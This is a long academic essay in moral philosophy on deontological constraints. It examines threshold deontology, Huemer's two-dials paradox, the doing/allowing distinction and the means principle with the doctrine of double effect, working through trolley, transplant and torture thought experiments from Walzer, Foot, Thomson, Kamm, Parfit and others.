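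The American political theorist Michael Walzer thought that someone who orders torture does wrong even when the torture is permissible. *Political Action: The Problem of Dirty Hands* (1973) describes a politician who has just taken office during a long colonial war. His officials ask him to authorize the torture of a captured rebel leader, who probably knows where bombs are hidden in apartment buildings around the city. The bombs will go off within a day. The politician believes that torture is always wrong, but he gives the order because he thinks he must, for the sake of the people in the buildings. Walzer thinks that he was right to do so, but that he also committed a moral crime and should feel guilty. We would think less of him if he did not. Ideally he would also accept some punishment or penance, though Walzer admits that there is usually nobody to impose it on a politician.

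This looks confused to a consequentialist. If ordering the torture was the best thing the politician could do, his guilt is at most a useful feeling, for the reasons Smart gave about people who are too squeamish to frame the innocent. Alexander and Moore similarly object that if a theory calls an act wrong but praises the person who does it, someone facing the choice will not know whether to avoid the wrong or seek the praise. But Walzer's politician knows what to do, and the wrong that remains concerns what he owes afterwards.

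Ross had described a milder form of this. Someone who breaks a promise in order to help accident victims has done right, but should feel some compunction and has a duty to make it up to the person they promised. This seems correct, and it suggests that a threshold deontologist should not think a constraint vanishes at the threshold T. The tortured person suffers the same thing, without having agreed to it, whether the order saves a hundred people or ten thousand. The larger number may justify the politician's order, but the victim still has a complaint. That complaint is much weaker if the victim is the man who planted the bombs, so the encyclopedia's version, with an innocent victim, is a harder test.

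### Where the threshold lies

One of Alexander's objections to thresholds is that any particular number seems arbitrary. He asks why it should be 1,000 and not 900 or 2,000. If the threshold is 1,000, the sheriff must let 999 people die rather than kill one, but he may kill one to save 1,000. The thousandth person matters no more than any of the others, yet adding him makes the killing permissible.

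Anthony Ellis argued that nobody can say at what point preventing deaths begins to outweigh the wrong of murder. In his example, as Cook describes it, terrorists will blow up a plane with 400 people on board unless we murder someone. Killing one person to save one is wrong, and threshold deontologists will probably say that killing one to save 400 is right, so the change must come somewhere in between. But on their view murder is wrong in itself, while the deaths count as results to be prevented. Ellis thought nobody could locate the change because these two considerations have no common scale.

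The usual reply is that the threshold is vague in the way baldness is. Some men are clearly bald, though no exact number of hairs separates them from the rest. Anscombe, though an absolutist, gave the best statement of this reply. When critics asked her where to draw the line between deaths that are a means and deaths that are incidental, she quoted Samuel Johnson's remark that the existence of twilight does not stop us telling day from night. A threshold deontologist can say the same about how many lives are enough to override a constraint.

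Cook prefers a range to a single point. In his illustration, killing one person is forbidden if it saves fewer than fifty people, optional if it saves between fifty and a hundred, and required if it saves more than a hundred. The middle range matches the numbers about which people are unsure, and he would locate it by asking what most people think. This may describe ordinary morality well, but it replaces one boundary with two, and each raises the same question as the single boundary did. A survey could also show that people become unsure at about fifty without showing why they are right to.

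Vagueness therefore explains why there is no sharp difference between 999 and 1,000, but not why the uncertain zone lies in the hundreds rather than the tens. This is a gap in the theory, but other theories have similar gaps. Anyone who thinks a lie is justified to save a life but not to save a penny believes in a boundary they can't locate, and few people would give up the belief for that reason.

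Another of Alexander's objections is harder to dismiss as a matter of vagueness. Suppose a bomb threatens 999 people in a building, and killing an innocent bystander would save them. If the threshold T is 1,000, the agent may not kill the bystander. But if he pushes a passer-by into the building, 1,000 people are in danger. He may then kill the bystander, and the passer-by escapes unharmed with the other 999. The rule seems to let him gain permission to kill by first endangering someone.

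A threshold deontologist can block this by not counting anyone the agent endangered in order to reach the threshold. The passer-by would not have needed saving without the plan, so he adds nothing to the case for killing. This seems reasonable, since we do not generally let people benefit from emergencies they have staged. It is still odd, though, that the killing would have been permissible if the passer-by had wandered in by himself.

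A related puzzle is whether the person killed counts toward the 1,000. Suppose the bomb threatens exactly 1,000 people, and killing any one of them would save the rest. The rule forbids this, because it would save only 999. But killing somebody outside the building would save all 1,000, so the rule allows it. The agent may therefore kill someone who was safe but not someone who would have died anyway, which is surely the wrong way round.

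The best response is to make T depend on how serious the wrong is. Alexander and Moore call this a *sliding scale* and illustrate it by comparing stepping on a snail with stepping on a baby. It should take less to justify a lie than a murder, and it can also take less to justify killing a man who is about to die anyway than killing one who is safe. If T is 900 for the doomed man and 1,000 for the outsider, the agent may kill the doomed man to save the other 999, and should kill him rather than the outsider. But T then becomes a schedule of numbers, each of which needs defending. Critics also suspect that a sliding scale turns the theory into a kind of consequentialism in which each agent gives extra weight to his own wrongs.

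Threshold deontologists must also explain how to reason once the threshold has been passed. Suppose that killing one person will save 1,000, and killing two will save 1,003. The first option saves 999 lives on balance and the second saves 1,001. If ordinary consequentialist reasoning takes over above the threshold, the agent should kill the second person to save three more. A threshold deontologist can avoid this conclusion by requiring each killing to meet the threshold separately. The second killing saves only three more people, which is far below the threshold.

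### Huemer's two dials

Huemer (2009), in *A Paradox for Weak Deontology*, argues against a principle that absolutists and threshold deontologists share, that some ways of harming a person are wrong even if they bring others a greater but comparable benefit. His argument does not depend on large numbers, so threshold deontologists cannot answer it by moving the threshold.

Mary works in a prison where two prisoners, A and B, are being unjustly tortured with electric currents. She cannot stop the torture, but she can turn two dials. One raises A's pain by one unit and lowers B's by two. The other raises B's by one and lowers A's by two. Suppose that both prisoners start at level 3 and that she turns one dial after the other:

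| | A's pain | B's pain |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 | 3 |
| After the first dial | 4 | 1 |
| After both dials | 2 | 2 |

The constraint forbids Mary to turn the first dial, because that hurts A in order to help B, and to turn the second, because that hurts B in order to help A. Yet if she turns both, both prisoners end up better off and nobody else is affected. If a single dial had moved both of them from 3 to 2, she should obviously have turned it.

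Huemer adds two principles to derive a contradiction. The first is that if it is wrong to do X, and wrong to do Y given that one does X, then it is wrong to do both. The condition "given that one does X" is needed because someone defusing a bomb may have to cut two wires together when cutting either one alone would be disastrous. The principle doesn't forbid cutting both, since someone who is cutting the first wire ought to cut the second. The second principle is that whether some behaviour is permissible cannot depend on whether we count it as one act or two. The first principle implies that Mary may not turn both dials, and the second implies that this is still true if we count the two turns as a single act.

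A natural reply is that the prisoners would consent. A would agree to the first turn if he knew that the second would follow, and B would agree to the second on the same terms, so Mary wrongs neither. Huemer therefore supposes that each prisoner is so indignant at being tortured that he will agree only to the dial that helps him. If consent is what matters, Mary must leave both at level 3, although each would prefer level 2.

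But if Mary turned only the second dial, A would be at level 1 and B at level 4. A is refusing a plan that benefits them both because he wants a larger benefit at B's expense, and it isn't clear why a constraint against hurting some people for the sake of others should protect that refusal. The young man in Transplant, by contrast, is refusing an operation that would kill him.

Another reply is that Mary never makes B worse off, because his pain goes from 3 to 2. Huemer answers with the case of Jane, a sadist who finds a torture machine that is breaking down. The victim's pain is falling, and she turns up the dial so that it falls more slowly. She clearly wrongs him, even though his pain still goes down. However, Jane leaves her victim worse off than if she had done nothing, while Mary, by turning both dials, leaves B better off. So the defender of constraints can compare the combined effect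 of the agent's actions with what would have happened if she had done nothing.

Without a limit, this comparison would allow a doctor who saved a patient's life to punch him afterwards. Huemer notes that one can add the condition that each act must be necessary for the overall benefit to everyone, which both of Mary's turns meet and the punch doesn't. He thinks this condition is ad hoc and has absurd results. Suppose that Mary finds A at level 4 and B at level 1, and can't remember whether she or another guard turned the first dial. On this view she would have to find out before she knew whether she could turn the second, although the prisoners' situation is the same either way. Huemer also imagines that she turns one dial, leaves her job, and turns the other dial ten years later, when she meets the same two prisoners in another prison. Most non-consequentialists would say that she acted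 wrongly both times. If so, he asks why a delay of one second should be any different.

A defender of constraints can say that Mary's plan matters, not the delay between turning the dials. If she turns the first dial as part of a plan to turn both, she is doing one thing that helps both prisoners. If she turns it with no thought of the second, she is sacrificing A to B, and she cannot put that right ten years later by sacrificing B to A. The memory case is also less absurd than it looks. Someone who cannot remember whether she or a colleague made a promise has a reason to find out, because what she ought to do may depend on it.

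This reply implies that two people could turn the same dials in the same order, with the same results, and only one of them would act wrongly. Anscombe would not have objected, since she thought intentions often determine what kind of act someone has done. But it is a serious problem for non-consequentialists who think a person's intentions make no difference to whether her act is permissible. They need another way to connect the two turns.

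Consequentialists don't have this difficulty, because they approve of each turn separately. But they must also approve if Mary turns the first dial and then stops, leaving A at level 4 so that B can be at level 1. Huemer accepts this, and admits that most people will find it uncomfortable, just as they are uncomfortable with killing the healthy patient for his organs.

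## Doing harm and allowing harm

Anyone who accepts a constraint against killing has to explain why it forbids the surgeon's act but not the tram driver's, since each would kill one person to save five. Defenders of double effect explain this by what each agent intends. Foot once found that explanation conclusive, but by 1967 she thought the difference between injuring people and failing to help them mattered much more.

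### Negative and positive duties

A *negative duty* is a duty to refrain from something, such as killing or robbing. A *positive duty* is a duty to help, for example by looking after one's children, and Foot extended the term to cover charity. She thought that negative duties are generally stricter. Most of us let people in poor countries starve, and she thought this showed something wrong with us, but that sending them poisoned food would be far worse. Even a very strict duty to help has limits. For example, a father may not commit murder to feed his starving children.

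Philippa Foot's solution is to ask which duties conflict in each case, including the one where a doctor can use a scarce drug to save either one patient or five.

| Case | Duty to the one | Duty to the five | Usual verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tram Driver | not to injure him | not to injure them | steer towards the one |
| Scarce drug | to help him | to help them | save the five |
| Judge and Rioters, Transplant | not to injure him | to help them | do not kill the one |

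The driver can't avoid injuring somebody, so he should do the least injury he can. We can't argue from his case to those of the judge and the surgeon, who can avoid injuring anyone. By the same reasoning, we may refuse the tyrant who will torture five men unless we torture one, because our duty not to torture people is stricter than our duty to stop him.

Foot preferred this account to double effect because of another hospital case. The staff could save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but this would release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient whom they cannot move. His death would be a side effect, like the death of the patient who goes without the drug. Yet making the gas seems wrong, while sharing out the drug seems right. Foot can explain the difference, because making the gas injures the sixth patient, whereas sharing out the drug only fails to help the other patient.

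The account must distinguish injuring people from allowing them to come to harm. For Foot, we allow something, in the relevant sense, when we could stop a sequence of events already under way but don't. Allowing differs from simply doing nothing, since an actor who stays home on the night of a performance spoils the play rather than just allowing something to spoil it. Woollard's *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* (2012) compares Foot's view with rival proposals, such as Warren Quinn's, which relies on action and inaction, and counterfactual tests by Kagan and Jonathan Bennett.

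Foot gives the example of letting a beggar starve because medical researchers need bodies. She thought we would presumably see this as breaking a negative duty, although all we do is withhold food. Our aiming at his death seems to be what makes this so bad, so intentions may matter more than Foot allowed when she gave them a "subsidiary role".

### The passer-by at the switch

Thomson reduced Foot's solution to two claims, that killing one is worse than letting five die and that killing five is worse than killing one. She then changed the tram story. In Bystander at the Switch, the driver has fainted, and you are walking by the track near a switch that would turn the trolley away from the five men and towards the one. If you throw it, you kill one man, and if you don't, you let five die, which is the same choice the surgeon faces. But Thomson thought that you may throw the switch, so the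 claim that killing one is worse than letting five die could not explain why the surgeon may not operate.

The claim that killing five is worse than killing one also faces a problem. Suppose the surgeon's five patients need organs because he carelessly gave them the wrong drug, or even because he poisoned them to inherit their money and now regrets it. If he does nothing, he will have killed five people. If he kills a healthy person for the organs, he will have killed only one. Thomson thought it clear that he still may not operate.

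Thomson suggested that Foot could restrict the claim to what an agent does here and now. The driver is choosing between driving into five men and driving into one. The surgeon has already poisoned his victims, and his choice now is between killing the young man and letting them die. Thomson argued that the present matters so much because a person can choose only among the options still open to him. The surgeon may not kill a man to improve his own moral record. This seems right, and it answers the objection about the surgeon, but the passer-by case is still a problem for Foot's account.

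### Thomson changes her mind

In *Turning the Trolley* (2008), Thomson decided that the passer-by may not throw the switch after all. She starts from a version in which he can also send the trolley down a third track, where he himself is standing. She thinks he may not send it towards the workman when he could sacrifice himself instead. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *The Trolley Non-Problem?* quotes her comparison with someone who wants to give money to Oxfam but steals it because he doesn't feel like using his own. She also thinks morality doesn't require the passer-by to kill himself, so he may let the five die.

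Thomson then considered the case without the third track. If the passer-by would not have given up his own life, he can't decently make the workman give up his. Even if he would have, the workman has not agreed to die and is not obliged to. The driver differs because he will unjustly kill five people if he doesn't turn the trolley. Thomson concluded that Foot had been right, and that there was nothing left to explain about the passer-by.

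*Thomson's Trolley Switch* (Shaver, 2011) uses the counterexample of a blackened toenail to argue that a person's unwillingness to accept a harm can reflect badly on him without making it wrong to impose that harm on someone else. Someone who would not accept a blackened toenail to save five lives should not feel entitled to blacken another person's, but he should still do it rather than let five people die. Thomson might reply that everyone is required to give up a toenail, while nobody is required to give up a life.

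That reply doesn't help with an example in *Who Turned the Trolley?* (Kamm 2013). I may keep a life preserver that I need, even if five other people could survive by using it. But if I have a spare one, I may give it to the five rather than to one man who also needs it, whether or not he agrees. I would be imposing on him a sacrifice that I wouldn't make and that he isn't required to make. Thomson can say that I only let him die, whereas the passer-by kills. But then her argument relies on the difference between killing and letting die, when it was supposed to support Foot's reliance on that difference.

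The argument from the workman's lack of consent is simpler, but as Shaver points out, it makes the story about the third track unnecessary. And people who think the passer-by may turn the trolley already knew that the workman had not agreed.

Kamm raises a further objection that applies even if Thomson is right about the passer-by. Suppose the driver can stop the trolley only by setting off a bomb, and a fragment will kill someone nearby. He would otherwise kill five people, so on Foot's account he should apparently use the bomb. Kamm thinks he may not use it, or drop a man from a bridge into the trolley's path. Now suppose the driver is thrown clear and lands next to a switch. He is no longer driving into anyone, so Foot's account seems to forbid him to use the switch, but Kamm thinks he may. Even readers who are unsure about the switch will probably agree about the bomb. So how an agent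 kills must matter, as well as whether he would otherwise kill or let die.

### Two drownings in a bath

Other philosophers think the distinction between killing and letting die has no moral importance in itself. Rachels (1975), in *Active and Passive Euthanasia*, compares two men who each stand to inherit money if a six-year-old cousin dies. Smith drowns the child in the bath. Jones goes in to do the same, but the child slips, hits his head and falls face down, and Jones watches him drown, ready to push his head back under if necessary. The cases are meant to differ only in that Smith kills the child and Jones lets him die. Jones seems just as bad as Smith, so Rachels concludes that the bare difference between killing and letting die doesn't matter morally, in these cases or any others.

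The step to "any others" is the weak one. Kagan, who also rejects the distinction, criticised arguments of this form in *The additive fallacy* (1988) for assuming that a factor adds the same amount to the moral total wherever it occurs. *The Significance of Value Additivity* gives the example of a knife and fork, which are worth much more together than separately. Moral factors may combine in similar ways.

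Suppose, for instance, that an act which leads to someone's death is justified only if it does enough good, and that killing requires ten times as much good as letting die. Count each life as 1 unit of good. Giving the drug to five patients does 5 units of good, and letting one patient die requires only 1, so it is permissible. Cutting up the young man also does 5 units of good, but killing him requires 10, so it is wrong. The inheritance does not count toward justifying a child's death, so neither Smith nor Jones is justified, and the higher requirement for Smith does not change the verdict.

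Someone could still ask why Smith isn't more to blame, since his act needed a stronger justification and had none. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Quinn answers that blame depends much more on motive and expected harm than on how easily a right can be overridden. Break-ins by the police, for example, are easier to justify than break-ins by ordinary citizens, but unjustified break-ins by the police are, if anything, worse.

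Rachels's main concern was euthanasia, and he has a better argument there. A patient with incurable throat cancer is in agony, has days to live and asks to die. Doctors who thought they could withhold treatment but not give a lethal injection would be choosing the slower and more painful death. Rachels argues that if death is no longer an evil for this patient, the usual reason not to cause it is gone. A defender of the distinction can accept this and still forbid the surgeon to operate, because doing harm can be worse than allowing it only where there is harm.

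The multiplier of ten describes the distinction but does not justify it. Kagan challenges defenders of constraints to explain why doing harm should need more justification than allowing it.

### Henning's argument from inertia

Henning (2025, *Killing, letting die, and normative inertia*) tries to explain the constraint without meeting that challenge. He considers a trolley heading for one man, which a passer-by could turn towards one other man. Many philosophers think turning it is impermissible. Henning agrees, but only because killing the other man would be no better than letting the first one die. On his view, the killing doesn't have to be worse to be impermissible.

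His argument begins with rationality in general. Joel is about to receive one of several genuine $100 bills, which a machine will select at random. He asks for one of them to be replaced, although he accepts that it is as good as the others. Henning finds this irrational, because changing things takes thought and Joel gains nothing by it. People who calculated the effort of thinking before every decision would only add to that effort. They do better to follow the simple rule of changing what is going to happen anyway only to get something better.

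Let K be what the agent already knows. An act H *promotes* an outcome B if it makes B more likely than it would be without any further decision:

**P(B | H and K) > P(B | K)**

It promotes B *at the expense of* an incompatible outcome A if it also makes it no more likely that one or the other will happen:

**P(A or B | H and K) ≤ P(A or B | K)**

According to Henning's principle of *Rational Inertia*, an act that promotes some outcomes at the expense of others is rational only if at least one outcome it promotes is better than at least one of the others.

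In the trolley case, one man is on the track ahead and another is on the side track. If nobody intervenes, the man on the side track is certain to survive and the man ahead is certain to die. Turning the trolley reverses these outcomes, while the probability that one of the two survives stays at 1. Turning is therefore rational only if the survival of the man ahead is better than the survival of the man on the side track. By contrast, a captain has room in his lifeboat for one of two people in the water. Both will drown if he does nothing, so rescuing either raises the probability that one of them survives from 0 to 1. Rescuing one does not make the other worse off, and the captain may rescue whichever he likes, including a friend.

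This shows only that turning the trolley is irrational. Henning's moral premise is that, unless there are special reasons for it, an act is wrong if it could be rational only if saving one person were worth less than saving another. He defends this from contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that acts are wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle allowing them. Nobody has to accept a principle that treats him as inferior. So the passer-by may not turn the trolley, because she could justify turning it only by ranking the man on the side track below the man ahead, whereas she can leave it alone without ranking them.

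This explains the bath cases, since both men could have let the child live and neither had an excuse for choosing his death, whether by killing him or by letting him die. It also covers someone who starts the trolley himself, intending murder, and then repents. Once the trolley is rolling, the man ahead will die unless somebody intervenes, so the repentant man needs the same justification for redirecting it as anyone else would.

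Cases of withdrawing aid are a harder test. Suppose one trolley is heading for a stranger on the left-hand track and another for your friend on the right, and a boulder on the left-hand track will save the stranger. Henning thinks you may not move the boulder to save your friend. But if you put it there yourself, and only afterwards noticed the other trolley and your friend, he thinks you may move it. Jeff McMahan had explained such cases partly by who provided the aid, but it is unclear why that should matter. Henning argues that the inertia rule exists to prevent pointless deliberation, so it no longer applies when unexpected information arrives that might change the decision.

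This exception may be too broad. A passer-by who notices a switch has also received unexpected information about a new option. If the rule therefore does not apply to her, she is permitted to turn the trolley from one man to another, which is what Henning wanted to forbid. He could limit the exception to people who have already made a decision, but then an agent's past would matter again.

The argument also doesn't account for the cases that started the debate. If five survivals are better than one, Rational Inertia permits the passer-by to turn the trolley, but it doesn't rule out pushing a man off a bridge to save five people, or the surgeon's operation. Henning accepts that he can't explain the bridge case. He is inclined to deny that the survival of the five is better in the relevant sense, which would forbid all these acts. But almost everybody thinks the tram driver may turn, and on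 this view he would apparently have to stay on course too, since his five victims are the ones who will die if he makes no further decision.

### Does it matter to the person who dies?

Suppose a man will die painlessly tomorrow, either because a surgeon takes his organs to save five people or because doctors give the drug he needs to five other patients. He loses the same years of life either way, so it is hard to see why he would pay much to make sure that doctors let him die instead of killing him. Yet the surgeon must let five people die to avoid killing him. If the difference hardly matters to him, it is unclear for whose sake the surgeon must respect it. It would be circular to reply that he has reason to care because the surgeon would wrong him, since the distinction between killing and letting die was meant to explain why that is a wrong.

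Foot says that our moral system distinguishes doing harm from allowing it, but she doesn't explain why a victim should care about the difference. Thomson's later argument does better, because people do care who decides what happens to them, and nobody asked the workman. But nobody asked the patient who went without the drug either. A defender could reply that the drug was never the patient's, whereas the young man's organs are his own, so the young man has control over his body to care about as well as his life. This reply helps less with the workman, because the passer-by never touches him.

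Henning can say that the man on the side track has reason to object to being treated as inferior. But a passer-by might turn the trolley on a foolish impulse, without thinking less of either man, and it isn't obvious that this would insult anyone. Even if it did, the insult seems much less serious than being killed.

Rachels has no difficulty here, since he denies that the distinction between doing and allowing harm matters in itself. Its defenders may reject the test. A man loses the same $50 whether a thief takes it or a passer-by silently watches it blow down a drain, but most people think the thief behaved worse. The sceptic can reply that everyone benefits from strict rules against theft, and that strict rules against killing have the same kind of justification. That would justify keeping the distinction, but on rule-consequentialist grounds. Non-consequentialists who think it matters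 in itself must hold that a person can have a stronger claim against being killed than against being left to die, even if he would lose no more by being killed.

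## Harming someone as a means and harming someone as a side effect

A passer-by who turns a runaway trolley away from five men and onto one kills one man instead of letting five die. Someone who pushes a man into the trolley's path to stop it does the same, but most people judge the push far more harshly. In Thomson's version of the second case, which philosophers now usually call *Footbridge*, you are standing on a bridge over the track and see a trolley heading for five workmen. Only a very heavy weight will stop it. A fat man is leaning over the railing beside you, and a small shove would send him down in front of the trolley. Everybody Thomson asked said that you may not push him.

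The difference between killing and letting die can't explain this, because both cases involve killing. But you need the fat man's body to stop the trolley, whereas the passer-by doesn't need the man on the side track. Many non-consequentialists think this matters and hold some form of the *means principle*, the thesis that it is wrong, or harder to justify, to harm people by using them for others' benefit without their consent.

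### Kant on using people

The principle goes back to Kant's *formula of humanity* (1785), which requires us to use humanity, in ourselves and in others, "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". The word "merely" matters because Kant didn't object to all use of people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* points out that waiters use customers to get tips and customers use waiters to get food, and there is usually nothing wrong with either.

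Kant's example is a man who borrows money and promises to repay it, knowing he never will. Kant says the lender "cannot possibly agree" to this and so cannot share the borrower's end. His explanation is so brief that philosophers have drawn several different tests from the passage.

One test is whether the victim could rationally share the agent's end. A lender who needs his money for the rent can't also aim to never get it back, and a patient who is determined to attend his daughter's wedding can't also aim for a surgeon to take his heart. But two players who want to win the same championship can't share each other's ends either, though there is nothing wrong with their competing.

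Another test is whether the victim could have agreed or refused. The Kant scholars Christine Korsgaard and Onora O'Neill defend different versions of it. Deceiving or coercing people takes that possibility away, so the test works for the false promise. Kleingeld argues in *How to Use Someone 'Merely as a Means'* that it doesn't work for Transplant. Removing a man's organs doesn't make his consent impossible, since an extreme altruist might agree to it. On Korsgaard's version, the surgeon therefore doesn't use the young man merely as a means, even though the young man has refused.

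The simplest test is whether the victim actually agreed. Nozick relied on it, and the surgeon clearly fails it. Kleingeld thinks the test needs strengthening. She imagines a genocidal dictator who selects prisoners for deadly medical experiments. One of them, a convinced utilitarian, sincerely consents because the results will help so many people, and the dictator laughs at him. It would be odd to say that the dictator uses every prisoner except him merely as a means. On Kleingeld's reading of Kant, an agent uses someone merely as a means unless the agent, as a matter of principle, makes the use conditional on that person's actual consent.

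This test of actual consent fits Kant's remark that a servant must also will the arrangement with his employer, and it gives the right answer about the surgeon. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a problem for all such tests. A woman who stands behind a stranger to keep the light out of her eyes uses him without asking, but surely does nothing wrong. This suggests that the means principle should apply only when the person used is harmed.

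### Parfit's doubts

Parfit (2002), in *What We Could Rationally Will*, doubted that treating people merely as means is ever what makes an act wrong. He described a gangster who regards most other people as tools. When he buys coffee, the gangster treats the seller like a vending machine, and he would rob him if it were worth the trouble. His attitude is vile, but he does nothing wrong by paying for his coffee.

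Parfit also argued that we can harm someone as a means without treating that person *merely* as a means. Suppose a faulty machine is about to kill you, and you can protect yourself only by injuring a bystander, Blue. If you destroy one of Blue's fingers, you will live but be paralysed, and if you destroy two, you will be unharmed. You believe that only saving a life could justify such an injury, so you destroy one finger and accept paralysis. Blue hasn't agreed to this, but nobody who saw Blue as a mere tool would accept paralysis to save another of Blue's fingers.

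These examples don't weaken the means principle much, because it is about harming people, not about the agent's general attitude. The gangster doesn't harm the coffee seller. Destroying Blue's finger does harm someone as a means, so it needs a strong justification, but saving a life may be strong enough.

Parfit's argument about consent is more troublesome. He took Kant to mean that we must not treat people in ways they could not *rationally* consent to. He applied this to a version of Footbridge in which someone uses a remote control to open a trapdoor and drop a woman called White in front of the train. White could rationally give up her life to save five strangers, although she would not have to. Parfit concluded that she could rationally consent to someone else killing her for that purpose, so the principle permits it even if she would in fact refuse.

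Kleingeld objects that Kant never allows people to kill or steal on the ground that the victim could rationally have agreed. It also seems strange to give so much weight to the consent that White could have given and none to her refusal. Parfit claimed only that if killing White is wrong, Kant's formula doesn't explain why. He would ask instead whether the harm is necessary for a good aim and not too great in proportion to it. This test doesn't obviously distinguish turning a trolley from opening a trapdoor, since the same number of people die and are saved in both cases.

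Parfit also remarked that White would have no reason to prefer dying as a side effect to dying as a means. If he is right, defenders of the means principle can't say that using White would be worse for her. They have to say that she can have a stronger complaint without suffering a greater loss, and people who think that killing is worse than letting die face the same difficulty.

### The doctrine of double effect

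Catholic theologians made a similar distinction in the doctrine of double effect, between the harm an agent intends and the harm he only foresees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces it to Aquinas's discussion of self-defence. Augustine had thought that private people may not kill even to defend themselves. Aquinas replied that one act can have two effects, only one of which the agent intends. A man who fights off an attacker intends to save his own life, and the attacker's death is "beside the intention". But if he uses more force than he needs, he acts unlawfully.

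In 1949 Joseph Mangan set out four conditions under which a person may do something that will have both a good and a bad effect. They apply to Tram Driver and Transplant as follows.

1. *The act must be good or at least indifferent in itself.* Steering a tram is indifferent, and so is transplant surgery. One could say that cutting open a man who has refused is already wrong, but then the doctrine would have nothing left to explain.
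2. *The agent must intend the good effect and not the bad one.* The driver intends to save the five men, and the death of the man on the other track plays no part in his plan. The surgeon intends to take out organs that the young man can't live without, and defenders of the doctrine count this as intending his death.
3. *The good effect must not come about by means of the bad one.* The five workmen are safe as soon as the tram leaves their track, before it has hit anybody. The five patients recover only because the surgeon has cut up the young man.
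4. *There must be a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect.* Each agent saves five lives at the cost of one, so Transplant meets this condition if Tram Driver does.

The driver may therefore turn, and the surgeon may not operate because he intends the young man's death and uses it as his means.

Without the condition about proportion, people could excuse any harm by saying they didn't intend it. Foot compared merchants who knowingly sold poisonous oil for cooking with unemployed gravediggers who distributed the same oil to create work for themselves. Only the gravediggers aimed at the deaths, but a defender of the doctrine can call both groups murderers, because earning a living is not a good enough reason to kill people, whether as a means or as a side effect.

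In Foot's hospital case, doctors can make a gas that would save five patients, but its fumes would kill a sixth. This case is a serious problem for Mangan's conditions. Making the gas is in itself as morally indifferent as steering a tram. The doctors don't want the sixth patient to die, his death does nothing to save the others, and five people would be saved for one killed. So the doctors meet all four conditions, yet it seems wrong for them to make the gas. A defender could say that saving five lives is not a serious enough reason here, but it was serious enough for the tram driver. Weaker versions of the doctrine avoid this result because they only say that unintended harm is *sometimes* permissible, but they don't explain why turning the tram is permissible and making the gas isn't.

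### Thomson's test and the Loop case

Thomson's test for whether an agent uses someone doesn't require knowing the agent's state of mind. She imagined the victim vanishing just before the agent acts. If the agent could still save the five people, he doesn't use the victim.

She then invented *Loop* to show that this is too simple. The side track now curves round and rejoins the main track, so a trolley that turns onto it will come back and hit the five from the other side. The one man on the side track is so fat that his body will stop the trolley first. (If it goes straight on, the bodies of the five will stop it before it reaches him.)

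| Case | If the one man vanished first | Does the rescue need him? | Thomson's verdict in 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander at the Switch | the five would still live | no | the passer-by may turn the trolley |
| Footbridge | the five would die | yes | you may not push him |
| Loop | the five would die | yes | the passer-by may turn the trolley |

Thomson thought that an extra bit of track couldn't make a major moral difference, and that the passer-by may therefore turn the trolley in Loop if he may do so in the ordinary case. Yet in Loop he needs the fat man's body as much as the surgeon needs the young man's in Transplant. She doubted that any plausible account of "using" would imply that the surgeon uses his victim but the passer-by in Loop doesn't. If she was right, the wrong in Transplant can't be that the surgeon uses somebody. The gas case also led her toward this conclusion, since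 the doctors would act wrongly without using anybody.

Defenders of the means principle can say that the passer-by may not turn the trolley in Loop. Thomson's remark about the extra track is less persuasive than it sounds, because the track determines whether the five can survive without the fat man's body, and defenders of the principle think that is important. But taking this position means giving up the judgment that turning the trolley is permissible either in both Loop and the ordinary case or in neither, and many people who share that judgment will be more confident of it than of the principle.

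Kamm tries to keep both. She argues that the passer-by in Loop needn't intend the trolley to hit the fat man. He turns it to get it away from the five, as in the ordinary case. Turning it creates a new danger, because the trolley will come round again towards the five, and the fat man's body will stop it. The passer-by wouldn't turn the trolley if the man weren't there, but Kamm thinks acting *on condition that* something will happen is different from acting *in order to* make it happen.

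Kamm compares this with bombing a munitions factory when the explosion will kill a few children nearby. The raid is worthwhile only because the children's grieving parents will be unable to rebuild the factory quickly. She thinks the pilots may still bomb the factory, provided they do nothing extra to kill the children. Similarly, the passer-by may turn the trolley but may not give it an additional push to make sure it hits the man. This is ingenious, but a passer-by who checks that the man is fat enough before touching the switch does seem to be relying on the man's body, and the man would probably feel just as used.

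Thomson's own solution in 1985 replaced the idea of using people with two others. The passer-by saves the five by making something that already threatens them threaten one man instead, and the steps he takes to do so don't in themselves infringe anyone's rights, since turning a trolley onto an empty track would wrong nobody. The surgeon doesn't redirect a threat, because he doesn't make the patients' organ failure threaten the young man. In Footbridge you redirect the trolley's threat, but you do so by toppling a man off a bridge, which would infringe his rights even if he landed unhurt.

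Thomson argues that wobbling the handrail to make the man fall would infringe his rights even though you don't push him, because your means include everything you have to achieve by wobbling it, including his fall. Her account also explains the gas case, because the doctors would save the patients from one threat by creating another. But she admitted that it wasn't clear to her why people should be free to save lives by redirecting a threat but not in other ways. She later decided that the passer-by may not turn the trolley after all, which removed the exemption she had been trying to explain.

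### How close is too close?

Anyone who relies on intentions to judge actions has to say what an agent intends, and an agent can describe his own aims very narrowly. In Foot's example, a fat man is stuck in the exit of a cave, and the explorers trapped behind him will drown in rising floodwater unless they use their dynamite. They blow him up and say they only wanted him out of the way. If defenders of double effect reject this excuse, as Foot thought they should, they need a criterion for when a death is too close to the agent's aim to count as a side effect.

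The surgeon can make the same excuse, since he would be delighted if the young man survived without a heart. You would be equally pleased if the fat man got up unhurt after stopping the trolley. On a strict view of intention, only the judge in these cases intends a death, because his plan requires his victim to die. The philosopher of law H. L. A. Hart had made a similar point about operations that crush an unborn child's skull to save the mother. Catholics condemned them as intentional killing, but the child's death itself does nothing to save her.

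One might treat anything very close to the agent's aim as part of it, but people may then judge closeness by whether they already disapprove of the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who swerves a trolley away from a rare wildflower and onto a workman. The workman's death no more helps to save the flower than it helps to save the five men in the ordinary case, where we call it a side effect. Yet we are tempted to say that the man intended to kill the workman to spare the flower. If we call the death intended because we think the act is wrong, we can't then give the intention as our reason for thinking so.

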